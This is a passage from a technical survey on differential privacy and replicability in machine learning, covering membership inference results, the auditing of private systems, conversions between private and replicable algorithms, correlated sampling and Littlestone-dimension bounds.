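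The datasets are tiny, however, and the noise needed for a given ε shrinks as the number of records grows, so a bank with a million customers shouldn't expect the rates in the table. The credit models at ε = 0.5 were also close to guessing, so no bank would have used them.

Kulynych and colleagues used private gradient descent to train 50 networks on CIFAR-10 at each privacy level. They treated each network as ten yes-or-no classifiers, one per class. As privacy tightened from ε = 5.59 to ε = 2.22, average disagreement on these decisions rose from 3% to 5.5% and accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. For at least one image, the networks were evenly split. Fifty networks are enough to estimate the averages, but give only a rough idea of how arbitrary the prediction is for any one image.

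The usual ways to reduce disagreement weaken privacy. Under the simplest accounting, publishing five models with ε = 1 each, or an ensemble of them, can bring the total ε to 5. Kulynych and colleagues warn that training several private models and choosing the most accurate one breaks the original guarantee, unless the choice is also private. Even telling a doctor that a prediction is unstable could reveal something about the training data. Kulynych and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement before deployment, but leave open how to report it privately.

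### Can ordinary training randomness protect privacy?

If different seeds produce very different weights, that variation may hide individual records without added noise. Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested this on four datasets, with up to 25,700 training runs for each. Changing the seed almost always moved the weights further than replacing one example did.

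They then treated the variation between seeds as if it were deliberately added normal noise. When noise with standard deviation σ is added to a result that one record can move by at most Δ, the standard formula is

ε = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / σ.

For logistic regression on forest data, Δ was 0.063 and σ was 0.114, which gives an ε of about 4. The other three datasets gave ε values from 10 to 23. Using the largest movement observed in the experiments instead of the proven limit gave values from 1.25 to 4.22. For small neural networks, ε ranged from 43 to 87. An ε of 43 allows probability ratios of more than a billion billion, which provides no meaningful protection.

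The networks did worse even though their weights varied more between seeds. Replacing one example could also change their weights much more, especially if it came early in training. This fits Summers and Dinneen's finding that almost any early change causes the same kind of divergence.

None of these figures is a guarantee. The formula is proven only for ε below 1, and Hyland and Tople say that their results don't establish privacy, because they had to assume that the variation is normally distributed. They also assumed that the seed stays secret.

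Measuring variation in the weights alone is also not enough to assess privacy. The lookup table from the previous section could store its training emails in a random order. Its file would then look very different with each seed but would always reveal every email.

#### Evidence from membership inference

A more direct test is to attack the model. In **membership inference**, an attacker tries to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, developed an attack that accounts for the randomness of training:

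1. Train many models on random subsets of similar data, so that half of them include the record and half don't.
2. Measure how confident each of these models is in the record's correct label.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the confidence of the models that included the record and another to that of the models that didn't.
4. See which distribution better explains the confidence of the model under attack.

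If training randomness hid the record, the two distributions would overlap almost completely, but for many images they did not. With 256 of these models, the attack identified 8.4% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and 27.6% in the harder CIFAR-100, while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of images outside the training set. Training used standard methods to avoid overfitting.

These rates imply a minimum for ε. If training is (ε, δ)-private, the share of members that any attack identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members, plus δ. With a negligible δ, the CIFAR-10 result is possible only if ε is at least ln(8.4/0.1), or about 4.4. For CIFAR-100 the minimum is about 5.6. The true values could be much higher, because a better attack might identify more members.

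Carlini and colleagues argue against judging an attack by its average accuracy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of patients with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else is right only 50.05% of the time, but it still exposes those patients.

Language models have been harder to attack. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to run the same attack. When each model made one pass over the amount of text a standard rule recommends for its size, about 20 tokens per parameter, the attack's AUC stayed below 0.7. Of the 1,000 texts the attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were in it, compared with about 500 expected by chance.

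In these experiments, training randomness made the attack's verdicts on many individual texts unreliable, because they could change with the order of the training data. But the protection depended on how the developer trained the model. The attack reached an AUC of 0.753 against a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass on only about a million texts, roughly a seventh of the recommended amount. Against a model of the same size trained for ten passes on the full amount, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

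A weak attack's failure doesn't prove that a model is private, and attacks are still improving. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports identifying over 25% more training-set members than strong earlier methods when false positives are rare. Ordinary randomness may protect some records, but a patient can't know in advance whether theirs is one of them.

### Privacy limits the generalisation gap

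Membership inference works because models tend to do better on examples they trained on. Differential privacy limits that advantage, so it also limits the generalisation gap. The proof uses the swap from the previous section and assumes a loss between 0 and 1. Let R be the learner's average risk and T its average training error. The average loss on an extra example z′ is R if the model is trained on S, and T if z′ replaces a randomly chosen example in S before training.

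1. The two samples differ in one record. For any threshold t, the probability that the loss on z′ exceeds t is therefore at most e^ε times as large for the first model as for the second, plus δ. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives R ≤ e^ε · T + δ.
2. Subtracting T from both sides gives

R − T ≤ (e^ε − 1) · T + δ ≤ e^ε − 1 + δ.

With δ = 0, the expected gap is at most e^ε − 1, which is 10.5 percentage points for ε = 0.1. For ε = 1 the bound is 172 points, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 100. But the inequality in step 1 can still be useful for ε = 1. If the average training error is 5%, the average risk is at most 5% × e, or 13.6%.

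The same inequality limits how well a private learner can fit random labels. In the earlier example with ten classes and a risk of 90%, the learner's average training error must be at least 90%/e^ε. This lower bound is 33% for ε = 1 but only 0.3% for ε = 5.59, the weakest privacy setting in Kulynych and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. At that setting, a network could memorise almost every random label without violating the privacy guarantee, though the noise might prevent this in practice.

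Differential privacy, like max-information, still holds after any further analysis of the output that doesn't use the data again. It also provides guarantees for analysts who ask one question after another, and Bun and colleagues credit these guarantees with starting the modern theory of reusing a dataset.

### Which is easier to test?

Impagliazzo and colleagues argued in 2022 that replicability has a practical advantage as a form of privacy because one can test it efficiently by counting how often pairs of runs match. Kalavasis and colleagues also consider it testable with a reasonable number of samples, seeds and runs.

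Testing differential privacy is hard. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes the usual approach, which is to choose two datasets that differ in one record, run the algorithm on both, perhaps millions of times, and look for an output that is much more common with one than with the other. Such an output shows that the algorithm isn't private, but failing to find one proves little, because the problem might affect a different pair of datasets or a rarer output.

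Gilbert and McMillan show that this difficulty is unavoidable when a tester can only run the algorithm and look at its outputs. With δ = 0, no number of runs can verify privacy. An output that occurs once in a trillion runs on one dataset and never on its neighbour violates the definition for every ε, but a tester would probably never see it. *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that, for a completely unknown algorithm, no procedure can in general even disprove privacy with δ = 0.

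A privacy guarantee can be tested efficiently if it allows failures on both unlikely outputs and unlikely datasets. Even then, Gilbert and McMillan's test takes about 1/δ² runs per dataset, which is a million runs for δ = 0.001 and 10¹⁶ for δ = 10⁻⁸.

Part of replicability's advantage comes from comparing different kinds of test. Matching outputs are weak evidence about sources that the tester hasn't tried. Suppose an algorithm answers "mostly heads" whenever the share of heads in a million tosses exceeds some fixed, undisclosed cut-off near one half. Two runs disagree more than 1% of the time only if the coin's bias is within about 0.0013 of the cut-off. If a tester tried coins with random biases, each would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of falling in that range. A fair comparison would be with the relaxed form of privacy, which covers only typical datasets and is also testable.

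Reproducibility does have some advantage over differential privacy when it comes to testing. A tester can easily see when two outputs don't match, but has to estimate and compare two probabilities to detect a privacy violation. A bank that will use its algorithm on only one source of data may also not need to know how it behaves on other sources.

But every run in a replicability test needs a fresh sample, whereas a privacy test can use invented datasets. The bank's fraud estimate took about 128,000 transactions per run, so 300 pairs of runs would use about 77 million.

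Passing a replicability test doesn't establish differential privacy either. The algorithm that looks for one fixed sequence of records would give matching outputs in every pair of runs anyone could realistically carry out, yet it isn't differentially private for any δ below 1. A hospital that has promised its patients differential privacy therefore needs a mathematical proof for its algorithm, along with tests that might catch mistakes in the proof or the code.

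## Converting private algorithms into replicable ones and back

A hospital may have to guarantee its patients differential privacy, while outside researchers want to confirm its results on their own data. Neither differential privacy nor replicability implies the other, but Bun and colleagues proved that, for a very broad range of problems, an algorithm with either property can be used to build one with the other.

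Their theorems concern **statistical tasks**. A task lists the acceptable outputs for each possible source of data, and an algorithm solves it if it usually returns an acceptable output. Examples include estimating a fraud rate to within 0.05 and learning a spam filter with at most 10% error.

Two guarantees are equivalent in this sense if every task solvable under one is also solvable under the other. Moran, Schefler and Shafer (2023), in *The Bayesian Stability Zoo*, call this "weak" equivalence, because an algorithm may satisfy only one of the two definitions. For example, the clinic's noisy average is unrepeatable, but another algorithm can estimate the same average replicably.

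### From replicable to private

Suppose a hospital has a replicable algorithm that chooses a diagnostic rule from 1,000 records, with ρ = 0.01. By the earlier calculation, at least 90% of random strings have a canonical output that at least 90% of samples lead to. The hospital can build a private version like this:

1. Draw three random strings.
2. Divide 180,000 records into 180 blocks of 1,000, and assign 60 blocks to each string.
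3. Run the replicable algorithm on every block, using the block's string.
4. Count how often each output occurred, and add random noise to each of these counts.
5. Return the output with the highest noisy count, as long as that count is above a fixed threshold.

Steps 4 and 5 are a simple form of **private selection**. Each patient's record is in only one block, so replacing it changes at most one of the 180 outputs. If an output changes, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, and Laplace noise with b = 2/ε hides a change of that size.

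If a single record makes one block return an output that no other block returns, publishing that output would reveal the record's presence. The threshold of 1 + 2 ln(2/δ)/ε, which is about 39 when ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, makes publishing such an output sufficiently unlikely.

A string with a canonical output should produce it in at least 54 of its 60 blocks on average. The noise would push such a count below 39 less than 0.1% of the time. The chance that none of the three strings has a canonical output is at most 0.1³, or 0.1%.

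The selected rule could still be wrong, because some strings may have a wrong canonical output. But a wrong rule would need to appear at least 30 times to be selected. If the original algorithm is wrong 0.1% of the time, 180 runs produce 0.18 wrong rules on average, so the probability of getting 30 or more wrong rules is at most 0.18/30, or 0.6%.

The privacy proof uses only the selection rule, so it holds for every dataset, including those on which the original algorithm behaves badly. For example, the earlier algorithm publishes its whole training set for 1% of random strings. With one of those strings, the 60 blocks would return 60 different datasets, each with a count of 1, and almost certainly none would pass the threshold.

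The hospital can publish its three strings, because it draws them without looking at the records and the proof holds for any strings. It has to keep the noise secret, because if the noise were known, the selection would be a deterministic function of the records.

When it uses a single string, the private version is also replicable in a useful way. Another hospital that runs it on its own patients, with the published string but its own secret noise, will probably get the same canonical output. The main risk is that the string has no canonical output. The probability of this is up to 10% here, and up to 1% if the original algorithm has ρ = 0.001.

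The threshold and the number of blocks both grow in proportion to ln(1/δ)/ε. Halving ε roughly doubles the data requirement, and so does reducing δ from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶. Ghazi and colleagues had used this construction to learn classifiers, and Bun and colleagues extended it to all statistical tasks, using several strings to keep the probability of a wrong answer low. Their bound also includes factors that grow with log(1/β), where β is the original algorithm's failure probability.

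### From private to replicable

Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one is harder than the reverse. Privacy keeps the output distribution almost the same when one record changes, but replicability requires this when the whole sample is replaced. Two runs must also draw the same output, even though their output distributions still differ slightly.

The clinic's average shows how much privacy this takes. With 10,000 patients and ε = 0.5, the clinic added Laplace noise with b = 0.0002. Two fresh samples typically have averages about 0.004 apart, and the total variation distance between the two noisy results is

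1 − e^(−0.004/(2b)).

With b = 0.0002, the distance is above 0.9999. The probability of a match is at most 1 minus the distance, so the two results can match at most 0.01% of the time, however the runs share randomness. With b = 0.05, the distance falls to 0.039 and the runs could match most of the time. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.07, and ε is 0.002, which is far stronger privacy than the clinic wanted.

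For general tasks, Bun and colleagues go through the two guarantees that survive further analysis, max-information and perfect generalisation:

1. Make the private algorithm more private by running it on a random part of a larger sample.
2. Strong privacy limits max-information, which measures how closely an output is tied to its own sample.
3. Limited max-information implies a one-way form of perfect generalisation. On most samples, no event is much more likely than under a reference distribution that depends only on the source.
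4. The output distributions on two typical samples are therefore close in total variation distance.
5. Both runs use the shared string to draw from their respective distributions in a way that usually gives the same output.

For step 3, the reference distribution is the output distribution averaged over all samples. Let p be the probability that the algorithm returns an output at least e^(2ε) times as likely on its own sample as under this average. If the output came from an unrelated sample instead, the same event would have probability at most e^(−2ε)p. With (ε, δ)-max-information, it follows that

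p ≤ e^ε · e^(−2ε) · p + δ, so p ≤ δ / (1 − e^(−ε)).

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, p is at most about 0.1%. Step 4 works because a limit on how much more likely an event can be than under the reference distribution also limits how much less likely it can be. If the event were much less likely, its complement would be much more likely.

#### Correlated sampling

Step 5 is called **correlated sampling**, and one way to do it is rejection sampling with shared randomness. Suppose the first run's distribution gives models A and B probability 0.5 each, and the second run's gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The shared string provides a long list of pairs, each containing a model, A or B with equal probability, and a random height between 0 and 1. Each run goes down the list until it finds a pair whose height is below its own probability for that pair's model, and returns that model.

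Both runs return each model with the right probability, and they usually stop at the same pair. At least one run accepts a given pair with probability (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55. Exactly one run accepts it if the pair has model A and a height between 0.5 and 0.6, or model B and a height between 0.4 and 0.5, which has probability 0.1. The runs therefore stop at different pairs with probability 0.1/0.55, or about 18%.

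They may still return the same model after stopping at different pairs. In this example, the models differ only 10% of the time, which equals the total variation distance and is the lowest possible rate.

For any two distributions on a finite set at distance d, the probability of different outputs is at most

2d / (1 + d),

which is 0.2/1.1, or 18%, when d = 0.1. The survey *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) reports that no method can improve this bound in the worst case. If each run draws uniformly from an equally large set of acceptable rules, the bound gives the same probability of a match as Svendsen's random ordering, the size of the sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. Special cases allow for improvement. *Optimality of Correlated Sampling Strategies* (2016) describes a method by Rivest for two sets that share a single item. With two such sets of 50, the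 runs match at least 1 time in 50, compared with 1 in 99 for the standard method.

Correlated sampling doesn't change the distribution of outputs on any fixed sample, so the converted algorithm is as accurate as the original private one and stays private as long as the string is secret. Publishing the string so that others can repeat the analysis would end that protection, which is a good reason to use the block construction when a result must be both private and publicly checkable.

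The standard method requires a finite set of possible outputs, because it picks items uniformly from the whole set. The clinic could meet this condition by rounding its noisy average to four decimal places.

#### Why the sample size is squared

Replacing all m records one at a time could change the log of an output's probability by as much as mε. For random samples, though, the changes mostly cancel, so the total is usually closer to ε√m. The conversion works only if this total is small, so ε must be well below 1/√m.

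The random subsample in step 1 provides such a small ε. If a private algorithm uses n records drawn at random from m, each record has only an n/m chance of being in the subsample, and ε falls to

ε′ = (n/m)(e^ε − 1).

For small ε, the total change is then about ε′√m ≈ εn/√m, so keeping it at 0.1 requires m ≈ (10εn)². If the original algorithm uses 1,000 records with ε = 0.1, the replicable one needs about a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The original algorithm's δ must also be below roughly 1/n⁴ multiplied by further small factors.

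### The squared cost is sometimes necessary

Bun and colleagues prove that no general conversion can do substantially better. Their example is a survey with d yes-or-no questions. The goal is to estimate, for each question, the share of people who would answer yes, to within a fixed error.

Without a privacy or replicability requirement, the number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of d, the number of questions. It grows roughly with √d under differential privacy and roughly in proportion to d for a replicable algorithm. Asking 100 times as many questions therefore requires about 10 times as many people under differential privacy and about 100 times as many for a replicable algorithm.

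The proof measures how well the published estimates match the accidental features of the sample. When a question has more yes answers in the sample than in the population, an accurate estimate will tend to be too high as well. Added over all questions and all m people, this correlation has to be at least about d. Each guarantee limits it differently:

- Under privacy, no individual may stand out. On average, each person contributes d/m, while someone who didn't take part would typically show a chance correlation of about √d. So d/m can't be much more than √d, and m must be at least about √d.
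- Under replicability, the whole sample must look like a fresh one. A fresh sample of m people has a chance correlation of about √(dm). So d can't be much more than √(dm), and m must be at least about d.

The second argument must account for the fact that a replicable algorithm may occasionally behave arbitrarily, and a few such runs could have enormous correlations. Bun and colleagues therefore first convert the replicable algorithm into a perfectly generalising one with far rarer exceptions. To do this, they run the original algorithm with several random strings on many samples and privately choose among the most common outputs, much as in the block construction.

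Other tasks don't have this gap. When the hypothesis class is finite and one of its rules labels the data perfectly, the number of examples needed for error α grows as 1/α with or without replicability. The direct replicable method draws a random error cut-off, then chooses at random among the rules whose error on the sample is below it. Converting a private learner would take a number of examples proportional to 1/α², so a direct method is worth looking for first.

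### People who contribute many records

Ordinary differential privacy protects one record, such as a single message, but a phone user may contribute thousands of messages. If replacing one message can multiply an output's probability by at most e^0.1, replacing all of one user's 1,000 messages could multiply it by as much as e^100, a bound too weak to protect the user.

The block construction solves this if each user has a separate block. Each user runs the same replicable algorithm on their own messages with the same public string, and private selection chooses a common output. Replacing all of one user's messages changes only that user's output.

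Ghazi and colleagues showed that only about log(1/δ)/ε users are needed, however hard the task is, if each user has enough records. A harder task requires more records from each user. They asked whether this would also work beyond classification, for example in regression. The conversion from private to replicable provides the missing step. If an ordinary private algorithm needs n records and has a finite set of outputs, each user can run its replicable version on a little over n² of their own records.

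The result is accurate only if everyone's records come from the same distribution. That is doubtful for messages, because people write about different things in different ways. The privacy guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption.

Converting a private algorithm into a replicable one and back can also strengthen its privacy. A developer can start with a barely adequate δ, make the algorithm replicable, and then use the block construction to make it private again with a much smaller δ. After the first conversion, further reductions in δ increase the data requirement only logarithmically.

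### Several tasks from one sample

Suppose a team has 100 replicable algorithms that each need 1,000 examples, and wants all 100 answers to match in a second run. If each has an independent 1% chance of a mismatch, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer will differ. As with a chain of queries, the team could reduce this to about 1% by making each algorithm's mismatch chance, ρ, 100 times smaller. That takes 100² times as much data, or about 10 million examples in a shared sample. For k tasks that each need n examples, the total is nk².

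Bun and colleagues noticed that using differential privacy as an intermediate step gives n²k examples instead, or 100 million here, and asked whether nk might be enough. *Replicable Composition* (Banihashem, Bateni and colleagues, 2026) proved that it is, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ρ. For the team's 100 tasks, nk is 100,000 examples.

Using perfect generalisation instead of privacy as the intermediate step avoids the squared data requirement. When k perfectly generalising algorithms run together, their ε values add up like independent errors, to √k times a single ε. Each algorithm therefore needs an ε that is √k times smaller than the target, which multiplies its data requirement by k, but all the algorithms can share the same nk examples. Correlated sampling then draws all 100 answers together as a single item. Mismatches therefore tend to occur together, so a second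 run usually reproduces every answer or differs on several.

This works only if the team knows all the tasks in advance. An analyst who chooses each question after seeing the last answer must commit to one answer at a time, so the mismatches accumulate again. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the analyst then needs about nk² examples.

### When the conversion takes too long

A conversion can require a reasonable amount of data and still be impossible to run. In the rejection sampling above, a run must try, on average, as many pairs as there are possible outputs. That is manageable for the clinic's 10,001 possible averages. But a neural network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 possible outputs, and each run would also need to calculate the exact probability that private training ends with a given set of weights. The theorem covers such a network in principle, but it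 doesn't give developers a practical way to make private gradient descent replicable.

Every step in the two conversions is efficient except correlated sampling. Bun and colleagues show that it probably can't be made efficient in general, by constructing a task that is easy to solve privately but hard to solve replicably.

The task uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can read it. Each example is an encryption of the same unknown bit, and the algorithm has to return any encryption of that bit. The scheme must let anyone turn an encryption into a fresh random encryption of the same bit without learning the bit. The Goldwasser–Micali scheme, which allows this, encrypts 0 as a random square modulo the product of two large primes and 1 as a certain kind of non-square. Multiplying either by a random square gives a fresh encryption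 of the same bit.

A private algorithm for ε = 0.1 takes 1,000 examples, adds ten encryptions of 0 and ten of 1, picks one of the 1,020 encryptions at random and re-encrypts it. The result encrypts the wrong bit with probability 10/1,020, about 1%. Re-encryption hides which example was picked, so only the encrypted bit could reveal anything about the examples. Replacing one example changes the probability of either bit by a factor of at most 11/10, which is below e^0.1.

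An efficient replicable algorithm for this task would break the encryption. Suppose one existed with ρ = 0.05 and a 1% failure rate. An attacker who wants to read an encrypted bit could do the following:

1. Encrypt 0, re-encrypt the result many times to make a dataset, and run the algorithm on it with a random string.
2. Re-encrypt the target many times to make a second dataset, and run the algorithm on it with the same string.
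3. Guess 0 if the two outputs are identical, and 1 otherwise.

If the target is 0, both datasets come from the same distribution and the outputs match at least 95% of the time. If the target is 1, the outputs can match only when one of the runs returns the wrong bit, which happens at most 2% of the time.

With unlimited time, an algorithm could solve the task replicably by brute-forcing the secret key, reading the bit and returning a fixed encryption of it. This is why the equivalence holds for the amount of data needed but not for the amount of computation.

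The conclusion rests on the unproved assumption that such encryption is secure. Bun and colleagues show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. A **one-way function** is easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If no such function existed, correlated sampling would be efficient, because both runs could pick the same random hash function and target value, then work backwards to find an output that hashes to the target. Separating the two guarantees therefore requires one-way functions. Encryption that allows re-encryption is enough to separate them, but whether one-way functions alone are enough is an open question.

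#### Parities

The encryption task is artificial, so we can infer little from it about which ordinary learning problems have efficient replicable algorithms. Until recently, every known efficient replicable algorithm that worked for every distribution was for a problem that statistical queries could also solve efficiently. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gave the first exception.

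A parity rule labels a string of d bits according to whether an odd number of its 1s fall in certain secret positions. Algorithms that use only approximate averages can't learn such rules efficiently, but an efficient private learner has been known for years. With noiseless examples, each label gives a linear equation about the secret positions, and ordinary algebra can solve these equations.

The ordinary solution is replicable when the strings are uniformly random, because a large sample leaves only one possible rule, but replicability can fail for other distributions. Suppose each string in a sample of size m has a 1/m chance of being one particular string that violates some linear condition, and otherwise satisfies the condition. About 37% of samples don't contain that string, so two runs work from the same set of equations only about 53% of the time.

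Noivirt and colleagues instead divide the examples into groups, each containing no redundant equations, so that changing one example has little effect on the grouping. They count how many groups lead to each set of equations and remove the sets whose counts fall below a shared random cut-off. The algorithm then takes the remaining set with the most independent equations and uses the shared string to pick a random rule that satisfies it. The chosen set still covers nearly all the examples.

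The learner runs in polynomial time but needs many examples. The number grows as d⁶/(ρ²α²), apart from a logarithmic factor, where α is the permitted error. For 100-bit strings with ρ = α = 0.1, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ examples, ignoring an unknown constant. The labels must also be free of noise, because researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from noisy labels.

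The result therefore matters mainly for theory. It shows that efficient replicable learning is not the same as statistical-query learning. It also rules out parities as a natural problem that separates privacy from replicability, though the encryption task still separates them.

### Other routes and other definitions

Kalavasis and colleagues independently reached a similar equivalence. They start from **total variation indistinguishability**, which requires the total variation distance between the output distributions on two fresh samples to be at most ρ on average. Like privacy, this property depends only on how likely each output is for each sample.

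Every ρ-replicable algorithm is also ρ-indistinguishable in total variation, because the total variation distance between two distributions is at most the probability that paired draws from them differ. Conversely, correlated sampling turns a ρ-indistinguishable algorithm into a replicable one whose paired outputs differ with probability at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ).

Kalavasis and colleagues also extend correlated sampling to some infinite sets of outputs. If the possible examples can be put in a list, even an infinite one, so can the possible samples. One can then mix the output distributions for all the samples, giving the first a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4 and so on. Both runs draw their candidates from this mixture instead of picking uniformly. They can use the same mixture without sharing data because it depends only on the algorithm.

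Their argument from privacy proves that a suitable learner exists, but it gives no general way to build that learner from the private one and covers only classification. Its bound on the number of examples needed is an exponential tower, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows with the private learner's sample size, n. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. Bun and colleagues give an explicit construction that works for all statistical tasks and needs only about n² examples, but it requires a finite set of outputs. It is still unknown whether a perfectly generalising algorithm can always be made replicable when the outputs form an arbitrary infinite set.

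Moran and colleagues collected the known equivalences for classification. Many of the definitions compare an algorithm's output distribution on a sample with a reference distribution for the sample's source, and differ mainly in how they measure the distance. Differential privacy with a small positive δ is equivalent to several of these definitions for any set of possible examples. They add replicability and total variation indistinguishability when the set is countable, and one-way perfect generalisation and max-information when it is finite. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that replicability is equivalent to privacy for classification on any set of examples, so replicability does not need the countability condition. Under all these definitions, the learnable hypothesis classes are those with a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure from the theory of learning one example at a time.

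Pure differential privacy, with δ = 0, belongs to a different group. Moran and colleagues show that it is equivalent to definitions in which one reference distribution has to work for every source. Any algorithm that is private with δ = 0 is also private with a positive δ, so pure privacy is at least as hard to achieve. Noivirt and colleagues use their parity learner to show a limit on converting replicable algorithms into purely private ones. Most researchers believe that some problems whose solutions are easy to check can't be solved efficiently, even by algorithms that make random choices. If so, any efficient general conversion must make the data requirement for some tasks grow faster as the permitted failure probability falls.

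One might hope that a weaker definition of privacy, perhaps one that covers only typical datasets, would make many more tasks possible. Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025), in *Differential privacy from axioms*, prove that this can't happen if the definition meets four conditions:

- Reordering the records or relabelling their possible values doesn't reduce privacy.
- A private algorithm can't reveal almost the whole dataset.
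- When several private analyses use the same data, the total privacy loss grows more slowly than the number of analyses.
- Increasing the sample size by some factor can reduce the privacy loss by the same factor.

For any algorithm that is private under such a definition, there is a differentially private algorithm that solves the same tasks with at most polynomially more data. The proof shows that if an algorithm's outputs varied too much between fresh samples, someone could recover most of its data by running enough modified copies of it.

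Several existing privacy definitions for typical datasets don't meet the third condition because their privacy losses simply add up, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. The polynomial increase in sample size can also be substantial in practice. The best known rate for combining analyses roughly squares the sample size, so a study of 10,000 patients would need about 100 million.

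## Weaker forms of replicability and what each costs

In classification, a hypothesis class has a replicable learner exactly when it has a differentially private one. Many classes that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense have neither, and the simplest example is thresholds on a line.

### Why thresholds are hard

Suppose a bank flags every transaction of t dollars or more, and a learner must work out t from labelled transactions. It can return the smallest flagged amount in its sample. This rule is wrong only on amounts between t and the returned amount. Those make up more than 1% of transactions only if no example fell in the 1% just above t. With n examples, the probability of that is at most 0.99^n, so 459 examples give at most 1% error with 99% confidence. The same bound holds whether t is a whole number of dollars or any real number.

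This is because ordinary learning depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. The VC dimension of thresholds is only 1, since no threshold flags the smaller of two amounts and passes the larger.

Private and replicable learning depend on a second measure, the **Littlestone dimension**, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make in a guessing game. In each round, the opponent names an amount, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong, provided some threshold still fits all the labels announced so far. With 1,024 possible thresholds, the opponent can force 10 mistakes by always naming the amount that splits the remaining thresholds in half. If the threshold can be any real number, the halving never ends and the dimension is infinite.

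The formal definition represents the game as a tree, with an input at each branching point and one branch for each label. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path is consistent with at least one rule. Blondal, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners*, point out that this dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, because the opponent can present, one by one, a set of points that the rules can label in every combination.

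#### From privacy to the Littlestone dimension and back

No private algorithm can learn thresholds over an infinite set of amounts, as Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, proved. Their argument shows that an accurate learner gives away the position of one of its m examples:

1. Whatever the learner does, there is a large set of amounts on which its behaviour is simple. The probability that it flags a new amount depends almost entirely on how many training amounts lie below that amount. This follows from Ramsey's theorem, which guarantees an orderly part in any large enough structure.
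2. An accurate learner rarely flags the lowest amounts and usually flags the highest. The probability must therefore jump by at least about 1/m at one of the examples.
3. If that example moves within the gap between its neighbours, the jump moves with it. Anyone who knew the learner's output distribution could find the example by looking for the jump.
4. Privacy requires the output distributions for all these positions to be nearly indistinguishable. That is possible only if there are at most about 2^(m²) positions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent.

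The final bound is weak because the proof relies on Ramsey's theorem. With N possible amounts, the learner needs at least about log\* N examples, where log\* N is the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting from N, to reach 1 or less. It equals 4 for N = 65,536 and 5 for N = 2^65,536. The bound is therefore tiny for any list of amounts that a computer could store, but it grows without limit as N increases, so no finite sample is enough for an infinite list.

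The same problem affects other classes. A 1978 theorem by the logician Saharon Shelah implies that a class with Littlestone dimension d contains about log₂ d functions that behave like thresholds on some sequence of points. If d is infinite, the class has no private learner and therefore no replicable learner.

Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, proved the converse for private learning. They take a player of the guessing game who never makes more than d mistakes and run it on a random sample. If it makes all d mistakes, it must have found the true rule, since otherwise an opponent could force one more. If it usually makes fewer, they train it on two samples and find an input on which the two models differ. One model must be wrong there, so they pick one by coin toss and give it that input with the other model's label. This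 adds a mistake if they picked the model that was wrong. Repeating these steps eventually produces either d mistakes or two models that often coincide. In both cases, the same accurate rule appears often enough for private selection to work.

Each round doubles the sample and adds more guesses that must all be right, so their bound on the number of examples is doubly exponential in d. For d = 10, 2^(2^10) has 309 digits. Later work reduced the bound to about d⁶ and then d⁵. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, October 2026) reduced it to d log d, about 23 for d = 10, ignoring constants. Their learner builds candidate rules from the data and favours those that fit more examples. Outputting a candidate that exists only because of one record would expose that record, so the learner also gives simpler candidates a bonus, which makes such an output very unlikely.

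On a finite domain, the conversion from private to replicable learning roughly squares this figure, to about (d log d)². The VC and Littlestone dimensions still don't determine exactly how many examples private learning needs. Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, constructed pairs of classes that match in both dimensions but need different numbers of examples, because the numbers needed for independent hard problems inside a class add up. For a rule that sets lower and upper limits on each of 100 features, with log\* N = 5, the previous lower bound was of order 100 + 5 and theirs is of order 100 × 5.

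### The price for a finite class

Every finite class has a replicable learner, so the question becomes how much data it needs. Let H contain e^100 rules, so that ln|H| = 100. Ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and the dependence on accuracy and ρ, the known costs are:

| Kind of learning | Examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 |
| Replicable, with a perfect rule in the class and a known input distribution | 1,000 |
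| Replicable, with a perfect rule in the class and an unknown input distribution | 10,000 |
| Replicable, with no perfect rule | 10,000 |

Until autumn 2026, nobody knew whether the perfect-rule case required (ln|H|)^(3/2) or (ln|H|)² examples. In February, Svendsen and co-authors had proved a lower bound close to the first figure. Their example has d dials with k positions each. Each rule has a starting position on every dial and switches on half the dial's positions from there. If the sample is too small, moving the starting position by one on most dials changes no label in the sample, so neighbouring rules usually lead to the same canonical output. Any small set of rules has many neighbours outside it, so the rules that share an output must form an enormous set. But an enormous set contains two rules so different that no single output is accurate for both, so the sample must be larger.

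They also found a learner that nearly matched the bound on this example, so proving a higher bound would require a different example. They were undecided on the general question.

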